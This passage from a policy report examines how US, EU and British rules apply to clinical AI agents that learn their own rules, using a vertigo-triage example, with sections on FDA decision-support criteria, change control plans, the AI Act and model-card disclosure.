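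The information criterion is harder to apply to a learned rule. FDA expects medical information to come from guidelines, peer-reviewed studies or sources that are "similarly independently verified and validated", and one clinic's habits are none of these. However, one FDA example is a program that was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites and suggests what to do after a mammogram. FDA classes it as a device only because doctors can't review its basis, and tells readers to assume that its examples meet any criterion they don't mention. Learning from records therefore does not seem to make software a device. A cautious developer would still find a guideline or study to support each rule. This is possible for the Hallpike test but harder for the full three-test rule, because experts disagree about the stepping test.

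Software does not meet the requirement for independent review if doctors cannot see the evidence behind its recommendations. In the mammogram example, doctors could not see which facts the program used, whether its developers had tested it on separate data, or what had most influenced a recommendation. The vertigo developer could add this information and avoid device regulation, or apply to FDA. If FDA judged the risk moderate, the developer would normally have to show that the software was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, or use a separate route for new types of device. A reasonable application would include software tests and a comparison with expert judgement on past cases.

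The rule is equally right or wrong in both cases. Showing the evidence passes responsibility for checking it from FDA to the doctor.

An agent that orders a test itself leaves no recommendation for a doctor to review, so it fails the recommendation and independent-review criteria. A state waiver like Utah's would not change this, because device law is federal. In a staged release, the software may still count as decision support while a doctor approves every order, but it probably becomes a device once the agent orders tests without prior approval. The clinic should settle the software's legal status before that stage.

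The closest precedent is UpDoc, an app that guides people with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin dose. FDA cleared it in December 2025 as a Class II (moderate-risk) device. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the patient's doctor defines the treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and a language model handles only the conversation. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarised the application, says the app blocks inappropriate dose increases when a patient reports new symptoms. The company did no clinical testing and relied on tests of the software, its security and its ease of use.

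That was reasonable because a doctor had supplied the rule, so the tests only had to show that the app applied it correctly. With a learned rule, somebody also has to show that the rule itself is sound.

### FDA's questions about generative AI and agents

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations for future applications, but it does suggest what evidence an agent might eventually need.

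The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it rates autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke with the same autonomy. By the same reasoning, an agent that orders Hallpike tests would need less evidence than one that sends dizzy patients home.

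FDA is considering laboratory-style benchmarks followed by tests in more realistic conditions, such as past records, silent trials, actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases, and prospective studies. For agents, the benchmarks would also test whether they plan within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed, and wait for a person before doing anything irreversible. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not propose separate regulations for agents.

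According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), developers are supposed to derive pass marks from a device's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for generative AI. The problem is especially clear with a learned rule, which may have no written requirement to test against until somebody asks the clinic what its rule is.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this because a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. Monitoring would have been the way to catch Boston's fading amiodarone alert, but it reveals a harmful rule only after people have been hurt. The trade-off therefore makes more sense for a rule that adds a harmless test than for one that withholds care. Lenz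 says FDA has been reluctant to accept such trade-offs in practice.

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating both independence and consequences but wants FDA to exclude tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

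### Approving changes in advance

A device maker must normally file a new FDA application to make a significant change, which would be impractical for an agent that revises its rules every month. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve specified changes in advance. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The method should cover the data, any retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how updates reach users.

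FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker then runs the agreed tests on each update and, if it passes, releases it without a new application. UpDoc has such a plan, but under FDA's clearance letter, a major change in the device's intended use would still need a new application.

A plan for the vertigo agent might let it add exceptions to the Hallpike rule, chosen from a fixed list of conditions. Each update would have to agree with the guideline, give the right orders for a set of fictional patients and complete a silent trial without a serious error. If an update failed any of these tests, the clinic would keep the old version. An update should not pass solely because it agrees with recent practice.

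How well this works depends on how the agent learns. Oldenburg and Tan's agent chose from 68 candidate rules, so its designers could list every possible change and specify how to test it. This works poorly for a language model that writes its own lessons, because nobody can list in advance everything it might write. Its maker could still get approval for changes in one safe direction, such as referring more cases to a doctor. Anything else the model learned could remain a proposal until the maker had tested it and, where necessary, applied to FDA.

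The supplier of the underlying language model may also change it without the device maker's involvement. In its discussion paper, FDA asks how makers should detect and handle such updates. A sensible contract would require notice of any change and let the maker keep the old model until it has tested the new one.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no general exemption for software that explains itself. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into a class that depends on the harm those decisions could cause:

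| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

The vertigo software would therefore be at least Class IIa, even if it showed a doctor all its evidence. If it could cause a doctor to miss a stroke, it would belong in a higher class. From Class IIa upwards, the maker must involve an independent organisation, called a notified body, before selling the software. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation of whether the device is safe and works for its intended patients.

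A hospital that builds software for its own patients can be exempt from many of these requirements, for example if no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. This exemption matters for learned rules because they are often local. In the United States, RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

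The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment:

- Data quality: the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
- Human oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Logging: the system must automatically record events while it runs.
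- Monitoring: the maker must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use.

The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as could happen if an agent learned from records of its own orders. Changes to these systems do not require a new assessment if the maker specified them at the first one, much as under an American change control plan.

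These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The 2028 date would apply to the vertigo agent even if it were stand-alone software, because it is high-risk as a medical device. The 2027 date applies to emergency triage systems because they are on the Act's own list of high-risk uses.

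The duties may also become lighter. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission can now limit them where other laws, including medical device laws, already give equivalent protection. Until the new dates, device law remains the main check on medical AI in the EU.

Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have faced stricter requirements for monitoring devices already in use and reporting incidents. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American regulators were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026.

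### Disclosure in American health records

A separate American rule applies to the electronic record systems in which much decision support runs. It requires developers that supply a predictive tool as part of a federally certified system to disclose how the tool was built, trained and validated. People often call this disclosure a "model card". More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

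*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule from ASTP/ONC, the federal office in charge of certification, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would abolish the required model cards. The office argues that the cards have not shown clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their disclosures in place until it is final.

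A hospital's analysts can use model cards before buying a tool, even if the office is right that few clinicians read them. For example, a card that stated how Epic's developers defined sepsis could have warned buyers about the weakness of the company's first model. Either way, the requirement has a large gap because it does not cover an agent that a clinic buys separately from its record system.

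### Needless barrier or missing check?

Supporters of the 2026 guidance say the old policy made software worse. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes the complaint that developers had to invent choices even where guidelines pointed to one best option. In the vertigo clinic, a developer might have listed inferior tests beside the Hallpike test to avoid device regulation, which would have added clutter without making anyone safer.

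Critics worry about how much software now escapes review. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) agrees that clinicians should understand why software makes a recommendation, but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that automation bias is real. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* finds more flexibility in some areas but no complete revision.

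The supporters have the better argument on single recommendations, at least where a current guideline clearly supports the recommended option. The critics are right about the gap, but most of it existed before 2026, since FDA did not routinely check the explanations of software outside device regulation under the 2022 guidance either. The gap matters more now because more software can avoid review, and it would grow again if hospitals lost the model cards. It is also hard to measure because makers of software outside device regulation do not have to report malfunctions to FDA.

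Regulators could make a modest improvement by requiring developers who use the exemption to publish their validation results. Software that gives a single recommendation could stay on the market, and outside researchers could look for bad rules without waiting for doctors to notice them in individual patients.

### What each duty checks

Many of these duties make a check possible, but fulfilling them does not mean the check has been done. The table separates fidelity (whether a learned rule matches the clinic's own rule) from clinical validity (whether following the rule is good for patients).

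| Duty | What it tests | Who has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a recommendation (US) | Neither, by itself | The clinician |
| Software tests for FDA | Whether the program applies the rule it was given | The maker and FDA |
| Clinical evaluation (EU) | Clinical validity | The maker and, for higher-risk software, a notified body |
| Data quality (AI Act) | Part of fidelity, if the data include the clinic's own practice | The maker |
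| Human oversight (AI Act) | Neither, by itself | The clinician |
| Logging (AI Act) | Neither, but later checks depend on it | Whoever reviews the logs |
| Monitoring in use | Clinical validity, if it includes patients' outcomes | The maker, with data from the clinic |
| Change control plan (US) | Whatever the agreed tests measure | FDA in advance, then the maker |

Regulators give fidelity the least attention. A maker may sell the same agent to hundreds of clinics, and a regulator can't compare its rules with each clinic's protocol. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act specifically requires the head of a clinic to read an agent's learned rules and confirm that they are the clinic's own, although this would be one of the easiest checks to do.
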